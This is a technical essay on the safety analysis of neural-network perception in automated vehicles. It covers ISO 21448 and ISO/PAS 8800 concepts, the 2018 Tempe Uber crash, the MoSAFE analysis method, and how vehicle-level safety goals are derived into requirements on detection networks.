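Burton and Sämann and colleagues define "failure" differently. Burton applies the word to the network together with its post-processing, the software that filters or corrects the network's outputs. A failure in this sense occurs when a wrong output gets past that software and could lead to an unsafe action. Sämann and colleagues use the word only for the driving system as a whole. If the network misses a pedestrian, the post-processing doesn't correct the error, and a separate emergency brake then stops the car, Burton would count a failure but Sämann and colleagues would not. Two failure rates are therefore comparable only if both are measured at the same system boundary.

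The models also differ in what they count as weaknesses. Sämann and colleagues list five: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Burton classes lack of explainability as an exacerbating factor, which makes countermeasures less effective. This seems the better classification, because engineers' inability to explain a network's workings does not itself cause the network to miss a pedestrian.

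Abrecht and colleagues focus on root causes because one wrong output can have several. A network may miss a stop sign because of an adversarial patch or because the sign's design is new, and each needs a different remedy. They list fourteen safety concerns, up from nine in the group's earlier work, and sort them into four categories: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the characteristics of DNNs, and analysis and evaluation. They define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency. The last category fits that definition poorly, because a badly chosen test can leave a weakness in the network undiscovered but does not create one. The list therefore works better as a checklist for a development team than as a strict set of causes.

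STEAM's main addition is to consider how long errors last. If a detector loses a stationary car for one frame, the vehicle can compensate by braking slightly harder afterwards, but if the loss lasts several seconds, even full braking may not prevent a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define a hazardous error pattern, which specifies how many errors, over what period, can cause the hazardous behaviour.

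They also sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the sensor input, the harm, or both. The colour of an obstacle affects only the input, road friction affects only the harm because it changes the braking distance, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. An analyst can therefore ignore colour when working out how severe a crash would be, but not when estimating how often the detector will miss something.

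### Specification and performance insufficiencies

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of an object detector. If the specified detection range is too short for the ODD, a detector that meets the specification perfectly is still unsafe, so the insufficiency is one of specification. If the range is adequate but the detector misses too many obstacles within it, the insufficiency is one of performance.

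Insufficiencies of specification and of performance are hard to separate in a learned function, because training data take the place of a detailed specification. For example, a detector might miss people in wheelchairs when its training images contain none. If the written requirement is to detect pedestrians, a safety engineer would probably record a performance insufficiency. But if the labelling instructions defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the network learned what its data specified, and the engineer could just as well record an insufficiency of specification. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists under-specification as a cause of poor generalisation, which would make the performance insufficiency a result of the insufficiency of specification.

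The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. The developer has to rewrite the requirement to include wheelchairs and also add wheelchair images to the training data. Rewriting the requirement does not change the network, and if the requirement stays the same, the new images may improve the network but the test team has no obligation to check the result.

Even a careful specification leaves gaps. Abrecht and colleagues point out that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs, weather and light, but not by every combination of pixels a camera could record. The ODD description therefore stays coarse, and the developer has to rely on varied recordings from real roads to capture the details it leaves out.

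### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. This gives four areas, and development should shrink the two hazardous ones, known and unknown. If engineers know that the detector fails when the sun is low, they can retrain it, add a sensor or exclude low sun from the ODD, and then test whether the change worked. Clause 10 covers this testing of known scenarios.

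Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers cannot write a test for a condition nobody has identified. Clause 11 requires the developer to search for these scenarios, for example by driving in varied traffic, and to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Once discovered, a scenario moves into the known area. But new scenarios also appear, as they did when electric scooters arrived, so Clause 13 requires monitoring after the cars are on the road.

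Neural networks make the unknown area worse because an engineer may know a scenario without knowing what triggers an error in it, and because the trigger may be hard to describe. For example, a network can pass a test of "pedestrian crossing at night" yet still miss a pedestrian in front of a particular kind of shop window. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a missed detection may come from an object's surroundings, or from something harder to put into words, such as noise or the general look of the scene.

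Retraining causes the other difficulty. Networks with equal test scores can have different weaknesses, so a new version may have triggering conditions that the old one lacked. The list of known conditions for the old version is a useful starting point, but the developer cannot assume that it is still complete for the new one.

### Multiplying the steps into a rate

For a triggering condition that the developer does know, the chain gives a simple formula:

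rate of hazardous events = λ(T) × P(E | T) × P(U | E and T)

Here λ(T) is how often the triggering condition *T* occurs per kilometre. P(E | T) is the probability that the network's output is dangerously wrong when *T* occurs. P(U | E and T) is the probability that the rest of the system fails to compensate for the error, given both the error and the condition. Suppose the condition occurs once per 1,000 km, the network makes a dangerous error in 2% of these cases, and the other components fail to compensate for 1% of the errors. The rate of hazardous events is then 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0000002 per kilometre, or one per 5 million km.

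The developer then adds up the rates for all known conditions, avoiding double counting, and includes an allowance for conditions the analysis has missed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's safety case template includes such an allowance. This allowance is probably the least certain number in the sum.

The formula is correct, but it is easy to use a failure probability measured over all conditions where one measured under *T* is needed. For example, the compensating component could be a second camera with its own network that fails to compensate for 1% of all errors. If *T* is a low sun, the glare affects both cameras, and the second one may fail in half of these cases. The rate is then 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one hazardous event per 100,000 km, which is fifty times the rate calculated with the 1% figure.

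Errors also depend on each other over time. Suppose the 2% is the miss rate for a single frame, and the tracker can bridge nine missed frames, so only ten misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.02^10, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and if a pedestrian missed in one frame is also missed throughout the approach, the probability is close to 2%. Burton similarly points out that post-processing may filter out scattered errors, but that consecutive ones can be harder for it to detect.

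The way components combine determines how much dependence between their failures matters. In one of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, either a long run of missed detections or a badly wrong speed estimate can cause hazardous braking. They add the two small probabilities, and the sum is never too low, even if the failures are dependent. Redundant components must both fail to create a hazard, so the developer multiplies their failure probabilities, and the product can be far too low if the failures are dependent. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore require an explicit model of simultaneous failures wherever the safety case relies on redundancy.

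λ(T) is itself only an estimate, as Burton notes, because nobody knows the exact mix of inputs on the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving at 45 mph under the control of Uber's software. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The slides *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) treat the crash as a case of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

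The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The system then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
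| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the system treated her as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

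The changing labels point to a performance insufficiency in the classifier. The timeline doesn't give the causes of the changes, so attributing them to a gap in the training data would be speculation. The rules that discarded past positions and gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no expected goal were design decisions. WNYC quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is an insufficiency of specification. A stable label of "pedestrian" would have let the software predict a path from her observed speed. Keeping her past positions when the label changed might also have been enough. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where the design did not expect pedestrians.

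The car could still have stopped if it had started braking quite late. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Ignoring processing delays, a car at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop within these limits, and the car covered that distance in the last 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time, but at 1.2 seconds it was too late.

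The safeguards that might have compensated also failed. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, the software suppressed planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, the system was designed to give a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake fully to reduce the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, its radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

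That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An analyst who had assigned the operator a small, fixed probability of failing to intervene would have made the independence mistake described above, because an operator who watches a car drive itself well for hours tends to stop watching closely. Burton gives this complacency as an example of foreseeable misuse, and also attributes the crash partly to Uber's management and the regulation of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had switched from two operators per car to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that this change had reduced safety redundancy.

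Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers knew this scenario in detail by then, so the claim, even if correct, is evidence that they had dealt with one known hazardous scenario but little evidence that they had dealt with unknown ones.

### Working forwards from weaknesses

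Safety engineers already have methods for tracing such chains. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an inductive method in which the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the effects of each failure. In ordinary software, the parts might be individual functions. A neural network has no internal parts with known purposes, so Burton's adaptation starts from the network's types of error and insufficiencies, and gives a cause and countermeasures for each.

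In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector, distribution shift can cause false detections. He lists no measure against this during development, but suggests a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during operation. For wrong classifications due to poor generalisation, he suggests a balanced training set during development and lists no measure during operation. Empty cells in a table of such measures are useful because they show where the developer relies entirely on one kind of measure.

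An FMEA of hardware can often use failure rates from experience with similar parts, but a neural network's error rate depends on the images it receives, so the FMEA table cannot supply it. Analysts can also list only those weaknesses that somebody has thought of, which makes FMEA better at organising known hazards than at finding unknown ones.

### Working backwards from errors

Deductive analysis starts with a failure and looks for its causes. For networks, Burton proposes starting with failures found during validation, tracing each to an insufficiency and its cause, and improving the system accordingly. Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 includes safety analysis based on test results. Proving the cause is difficult. To check whether fog made a detector miss a cyclist, an engineer would want an otherwise identical image without the fog, which may be impossible to produce.

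Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), avoids the problem by working backwards only as far as the network. Their main example is a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. The analysts interrupt the braking in a mathematical model and calculate the worst collision that could result from each total interruption time. Severity runs from S0 (lowest) to S3 (highest).

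| Total interruption of braking | Highest possible impact speed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

One long interruption is worse than several short ones. In the model, a single interruption of 2.39 seconds could lead to the same 6 m/s impact as two interruptions totalling 4 seconds.

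The next step back is the planner, which stops braking whenever the tracker reports no obstacle. The tracker before it can bridge short gaps in the detections but never adds any, so the detector must miss at least as many frames as there are time steps without braking. At ten frames per second, the car cannot crash for this reason if the detector misses fewer than 19 of the 150 frames in the approach.

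The analysis stops there because nobody can calculate which images would make the network miss the vehicle. Instead, the developer measures how often the dangerous pattern of misses occurs in each set of conditions, such as rain at night. Unlike an average detection score, this approach provides a requirement on the network that follows from the physics of the crash.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to that car, it predicted that 16 or fewer missed frames would be safe. They then removed detections for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, but the car collided in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The model underestimated how many missed frames were safe, mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate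 harder during an interruption than it did.

They then proposed to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames. This limit uses up most of the model's safety margin. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, and the runs covered only one scenario. A cautious developer would set the limit closer to 17 frames.

MoSAFE also requires a system whose parts exchange information that an analyst can interpret. In a design made mostly of neural networks, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so the analyst cannot state what a correct or incorrect message would be. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward reasoning does not apply to such systems.

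### Whether developers need to find the triggering conditions

ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue on the basis of MoSAFE that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A developer can divide the ODD into groups of conditions, measure the rate of dangerous error patterns in each group, and combine the rates according to how often each group occurs. The developer does not need to know why the network failed in any particular image.

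Burton takes nearly the opposite view of causes. He agrees that the safety argument for machine learning has to be statistical, but thinks it also needs an understanding of what causes the insufficiencies and how errors spread. Without that understanding, a developer cannot tell whether a measured error rate will still hold when conditions change.

Burton's argument is stronger when a hidden trigger varies within a group. For example, the rare low-sun frames from the earlier calculation could fall within a group called "clear daytime", and the developer could not tell from that group's average miss rate that customers who drive mostly at dawn and dusk face a higher one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's approach works if the groups separate low sun from high sun, but someone first has to suspect that the sun's height matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of common triggering conditions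 can help in choosing the groups, which narrows the disagreement. A developer needs to know which conditions make errors much more frequent, but does not have to explain every error.

### Whether these errors are systematic faults

A more basic objection is that a network's insufficiencies may be systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers. Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, which occur by chance at some rate, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in development and cause the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. A network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image in every car that runs it, and Sämann and colleagues describe its insufficiencies as "systematic and latent weaknesses". A critic could therefore say that calling them functional insufficiencies lets a manufacturer sell a product with known defects.

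Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that the faults in a detector are systematic. However, its inputs vary with sensor noise, weather and the appearance of objects, so it makes sense to give its errors a probability. They consider component insufficiencies to fall under both standards, but judge that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not adequately cover those of AI components. Burton makes a similar judgement about established software safety methods.

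The objection describes the network correctly but proposes the wrong remedy. Engineers cannot fix one missed pedestrian as they would a bug, because changing the network to correct it also changes its behaviour on other images. Every known pedestrian detector misses some pedestrians, so strictly applying ISO 26262's approach to software faults would keep all such networks out of cars. That policy may be defensible for some functions, but it would need an argument about risk, and calling the failures "systematic" is not such an argument.

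Cars with the same network can all make the same error, so treating the errors as random hardware failures would also be a mistake. When a component wears out in one car, it usually still works in other cars, but if a city installs an unfamiliar stop sign, every car with the same network may miss it on the same day. A rate of one hazardous event per 5 million km could therefore mean isolated events spread over a fleet or a cluster of crashes at one junction.

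Even with ISO/PAS 8800 in place, ISO deems ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology, plausibly including a small decision tree that engineers can read in full. ISO 26262 also still covers hardware and software faults in the computer that runs a DNN. To check whether a transient memory fault caused a DNN to miss a pedestrian, an engineer can replay the recorded frames through the original network on a fault-free computer. If the network misses the pedestrian again, the memory fault is not needed to explain the error.

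## Turning a vehicle safety goal into requirements on the network

Safety analysis sets a limit for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum rate of hazardous events per kilometre. The engineers who train the network need a limit on something they can measure with labelled images, such as the share of stop signs it misses. Deriving the second limit from the first takes several steps, and if any step is wrong, the network can meet its requirements while the car exceeds the vehicle limit.

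Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the steps for a network that detects stop signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show developers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800.

### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the semantic gap. It attributes the gap to surroundings too varied to describe completely, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to depend on human judgement. The last cause helps explain why the gap mattered less in older cars. "Stop for pedestrians" is clear enough for a human driver, who knows from experience what a pedestrian is.

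The people who label images have to decide what the detector should report as a "stop sign", even though the term looks easier to specify than "pedestrian". Regulations fix the sign's shape, colour and lettering, but they do not cover every image a camera might record of it. For example, they do not settle whether the detector should report a sign half hidden by a branch, a sign on the back of a parked lorry or a picture of one in an advertisement.

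Labellers may also contradict themselves. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent. Road signs are probably easier to label than web pages, so the figure is only a reason to check road-sign labels for inconsistency.

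Training a network on labelled examples leaves the semantic gap open. Burton and colleagues point out that the difficulty moves from writing the specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. They describe a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. If labellers treat every frame separately, the labels don't require the network's answer to stay stable between frames, so stability has to be a written requirement.

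### The safety contract

Even without a complete specification, a developer can state conditions that the outputs must meet. Burton writes such a requirement as a safety contract:

for every input i in I: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true

Here *I* is the set of all inputs and *i* is one of them, such as a camera frame. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the car. M(i) is the network's output after post-processing, and G(i, M(i)) is true if that output meets the guarantees. For the sign detector, *A* might be that a stop sign stands within 80 metres and the lens is clean, and *G* might be that the output includes a box around the sign.

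Guarantees can cover more than single detections. Burton's examples include a limit on consecutive errors, stability under small changes in lighting, and confidence scores that match the actual share of correct answers.

A single missed sign breaks this contract, and no known detector would meet it. Burton therefore also gives a probabilistic form:

[sum of P(i) over all i for which A(i) and G(i, M(i)) are true] / [sum of P(i) over all i for which A(i) is true] ≥ AC

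P(i) is the probability of input *i* within the ODD, and these probabilities sum to 1. The fraction is the probability that the output meets the guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions. AC is the acceptance criterion, which here is a minimum probability of success rather than a maximum rate of harm. If 2% of frames meet the assumptions and 1.96% meet both the assumptions and the guarantees, the fraction is 0.98.

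The meaning of the result depends on what counts as one input. If *i* is a single frame, a result of 0.95 could mean that the detector misses one frame in twenty on every approach to a sign, or every frame on one approach in twenty. The car would probably cope with the first detector but not the second. If *i* is the whole video of an approach, the guarantee can be that the detector finds the sign in time to stop, and the result is then the probability the safety engineer needs.

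Narrower assumptions make the contract easier to meet, but some other part of the car must then handle the inputs they exclude. In Hawkins's design, a program can reject images before they reach the network if they are too dark, too noisy, or show signs of camera damage. The car can then enter a safe state.

### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. This number and the number of stop signs the car is expected to meet over that distance determine the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the rules of the decision software determine how many frames must contain a detection. The maximum speed and the worst-case braking determine how far away the car must detect a sign. The result is Safety Requirement 1 (SR1): the network must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct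 location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.

Hawkins gives no values for the permitted misses, the number of signs, the frame rate or the decision rule, so a reader cannot check where the 95% comes from. An example with invented values shows how much these values matter. Suppose the car passes 200 signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, so the permitted probability of missing each sign is 0.5%. Suppose also that the decision software has three frames in which to find each sign and needs only one detection. The detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, as SR1 allows.

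| Dependence between misses | Probability of missing all three frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | 0.025 |
| After a miss, it misses the next frame 80% of the time | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 6.4 |
| Full | 0.05 | 10 |

The detector meets SR1 in every row, yet the rate of missed signs ranges from one fortieth to ten times the limit. SR1 therefore needs to be paired with another requirement to limit runs of misses. In this simple model, a miss rate of at most 31% on frames that follow a miss would be enough, because 0.05 × 0.31 × 0.31 is just under 0.005.

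SR1 also gives every frame within 80 metres the same weight. A car waiting in a queue beside the sign records hundreds of easy frames, which raise the percentage but come too late to help the car stop. Counting only frames recorded early enough for the car to stop comfortably would solve this.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that a fixed distance makes every late detection count as a total failure, although late braking can still prevent a crash or make it less severe. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it detects the sign at 30 metres, it crosses the line at 6.7 m/s and stops 7.5 metres beyond it, which is much less dangerous than crossing at full speed. But a fixed distance is easy to test and cautious, so it is a reasonable choice for a requirement on one component.

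### False detections and wrong positions

Safety Requirement 2 (SR2) limits false detections. At places on the planned path without a stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, however, the wording permits a false detection in up to 99% of them. It could also mean that the network must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would permit a false sign at 98%. The requirement should explicitly limit false detections to fewer than 1% of frames without a stop sign.

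Even a 1% limit allows up to about 360 false detections an hour, because a car recording ten frames per second records 36,000 frames in that time. Software that waits for several detections in a row would remove most of them if they were scattered, but some false detections occur in consecutive frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case from nuScenes in which a tracking program reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds.

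A developer can instead begin with the permitted rate of false braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) does this for automatic emergency braking. It multiplies the rate of false collision predictions by the probability that such a prediction makes the car brake. For the stop-sign detector, a developer would multiply the rate of false detections that last long enough to matter by the probability that one makes the car brake. As with the formula for hazardous events, neglecting dependencies can invalidate the result.

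Safety Requirement 3 (SR3) requires the system to place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign in the wrong place may appear to apply to the wrong road. SR3 has no percentage, so strictly a single error of 1.3 metres would violate it. It makes more sense as a definition of the "correct location" in SR1, with the 95% applying to both requirements.

### Whether a mean average precision of 0.90 is enough

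Developers rarely train a detector against three separate requirements. Hawkins combines them into one, Machine Learning Requirement 1 (MLR1): the network's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. The measure builds on three simpler ones:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 0 for separate boxes and 1 for identical ones. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5.
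- Precision is the number of correct detections divided by all detections.
- Recall is the number of correct detections divided by all real signs.

Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the threshold falls. Mean average precision averages this area over the object classes, and sometimes over several IoU values.

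An average precision of 0.90 does not imply 95% detection per frame. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 signs with no false detections, but never finds the other 10, however low the threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets MLR1 but misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

Raising the limit to 0.95 would help only partly. Average precision can't be higher than the highest recall a detector reaches, so a detector that scores 0.95 must find at least 95% of signs at some threshold. But the car runs the detector at one threshold, and at a threshold where it finds 95% of signs, it may also produce too many false detections.

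MLR1 doesn't establish SR2 either, because precision depends on the share of test images that contain signs. For example, a detector might find 95% of signs and report a false one in 1% of the frames without signs. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. On a road where one frame in a hundred shows a stop sign, the same 950 correct detections come with 990 false ones, and precision falls to 49%.

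Position is harder still, because IoU compares boxes in the image and SR3 is stated in metres. Suppose the camera shows a sign at 80 metres as a square 20 pixels wide, and the car estimates distance from the size of the box. A box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short has an IoU of 0.90, which most benchmarks would count as an excellent match. But the car would place the sign at 80 × 20/19, or about 84 metres, an error more than three times the permitted 1.2 metres. A stored map or lidar could correct the distance, but then the evidence for SR3 would have to cover the map or lidar too.

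Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the choice of 0.90 against all three safety requirements. The proposed check for SR3 is to calculate distances from the video and show that a box whose IoU is below the limit also violates the distance limit. This check is the wrong way round because it would show that the IoU limit is no stricter than necessary, whereas safety requires that every box that passes the IoU limit also satisfies SR3.

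A combined score also lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another. Hawkins accepts this trade-off, but SR1, SR2 and SR3 do not allow it. Even a detector that reports positions perfectly must not miss 10% of signs. Fixing the confidence threshold and setting separate limits on missed frames, false detections and position errors would be safer. Mean average precision would remain useful for comparing designs during training.

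Formal logic can expose gaps like these. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, studied an argument that a detector's enlarged boxes always cover pedestrians. The argument rested on two claims, that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled box in the training data and that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. They translated it into logical formulas and found that the conclusion did not follow, even under an extremely strong version of the second claim, because the argument lacked the claim that the labelled boxes cover the actual pedestrians. They note that a method that simply combines confidence in the two claims could have returned 100% confidence in the unsupported conclusion.

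### Stating the conditions

Machine Learning Requirement 2 (MLR2) extends MLR1 to a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain and fog (from none to high), three glare angles plus no glare, three levels of ambient light, obscuration of up to 50% of the sign, and damage from none to severe. With three levels each for obscuration and damage, this gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which cannot occur.

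MLR2 requires the score "over" these ranges, which could mean in every combination or on average. A network that scores 0.95 in nine conditions and only 0.45 in a tenth still averages 0.90. Words such as "low" and "severe" are also ambiguous until someone defines them with measurements, such as millimetres of rain per hour. Hawkins describes the list as simplified.

If the network meets its requirements in only some of these conditions, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team could, for instance, exclude thick fog from the ODD.

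Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether lidar-based car detectors that meet a requirement in one condition also meet it in another. Their system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold, to keep the average share of wrong detections among the rest within a limit. When they chose the threshold in clear weather and applied it in rain, the share of wrong detections exceeded limits set in advance. However, a standard score for how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections did not fall in rain.

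These results treat frames as independent, which they are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too little data to reach a conclusion for any limit. Their study also shows that a detector can meet a one-sided requirement by reporting very little. Thresholds that met the limit after a change of condition rejected most of the correct detections, and each one rejected is a car missing from the planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections that remain. For the same reason, a requirement that limits false stop signs must also limit missed ones.

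### A longer chain for lane keeping

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the intermediate numbers. Its example is a car that uses a network to detect lane markings and keeps to the centre of a motorway lane at 31 m/s.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
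| Perception | No error in sideways position above 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Estimate missing lane markings from earlier ones for at most 0.94 s |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that are correct, including correct reports that there is no marking. This chain improves on the BSI example by including how long an error lasts and by setting separate limits on recall and precision.

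The permitted error rate still depends heavily on how errors in different frames are assumed to be related. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability that the network fails in all of 143 frames to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent between frames, the network could meet this requirement while being wrong in 86% of frames, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about that small. If an error always lasted for all 143 frames, the permitted error rate would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

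Shahbeigi and colleagues choose a model between these extremes, in which the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 from one frame to the next, and obtain a maximum error rate of 2.7%. Multiplying 143 such probabilities reproduces that figure, but they exceed 1 from about the 76th frame, so the model cannot be right as it stands. The paper also gives no measurement to support the factor of 1.05.

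An error rate of 2.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the final requirement is only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify the lower figure by citing other safeguards in the system and offline validation results, but do not show the calculation. They derive the limits on recall and precision from the stricter 2.7%. A reader can therefore trace the reason for each step, but the reason for the accuracy figure is mostly engineering judgement.

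They also limit the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to "0.66 m". Squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 m² permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed at the perception level. Squaring the limit would give 0.44 m², but that would still only restrict the average.

Their treatment of driving conditions is more convincing. They divide the ODD into partial operational domains, such as a motorway in sun or in rain, and apply the performance requirements to each one separately. Together, these domains must cover every part of the ODD that affects the network. This removes the ambiguity in MLR2, since good results in sunshine can't compensate for bad ones in rain.

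Developers can also calculate how to divide risk among components. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of collision severity to limit errors in an object's estimated state, and a Bayesian model to limit uncertainty about whether the object exists. It then divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a group with its average contribution across all the orders in which the group could form. This method divides the requirements consistently, but the components' errors may still depend on one another.

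### Weighting errors by their danger

Recall counts a missed pedestrian 5 metres ahead the same as one 100 metres away on the pavement. IoU does not depend on which side of a box is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues show that a prediction with a higher IoU can be less safe. If a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box that covers only the left 24 pixels has an IoU of 0.60 but leaves part of the person outside. A box of 70 by 130 pixels around the whole person has an IoU of 0.44. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as wrong, even though a planner steering just past the edge of the box could hit the person only in the first case.

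Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. They enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors needed to achieve this on the training data, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their example. One bad prediction on the training data therefore makes every box wider, and the car may then brake for people who are not in its way. If containment were the only criterion, a box covering the entire image would also count as safe.

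In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a less drastic measure that scores how much of the object the predicted box covers from the car's viewpoint and whether the box places the object too far away. They average this with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that includes false and missed detections. In simulated driving, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit explains about 86% and 49% of the variation in collision rates, respectively.

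This is good evidence that the combined score is better for choosing between detectors. It doesn't supply a limit for a safety requirement, because a correlation between scores and collisions doesn't show which score makes a car safe enough. The result also comes from simulation. Liao and colleagues trained the SparseDrive planner using a related measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, and report that its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

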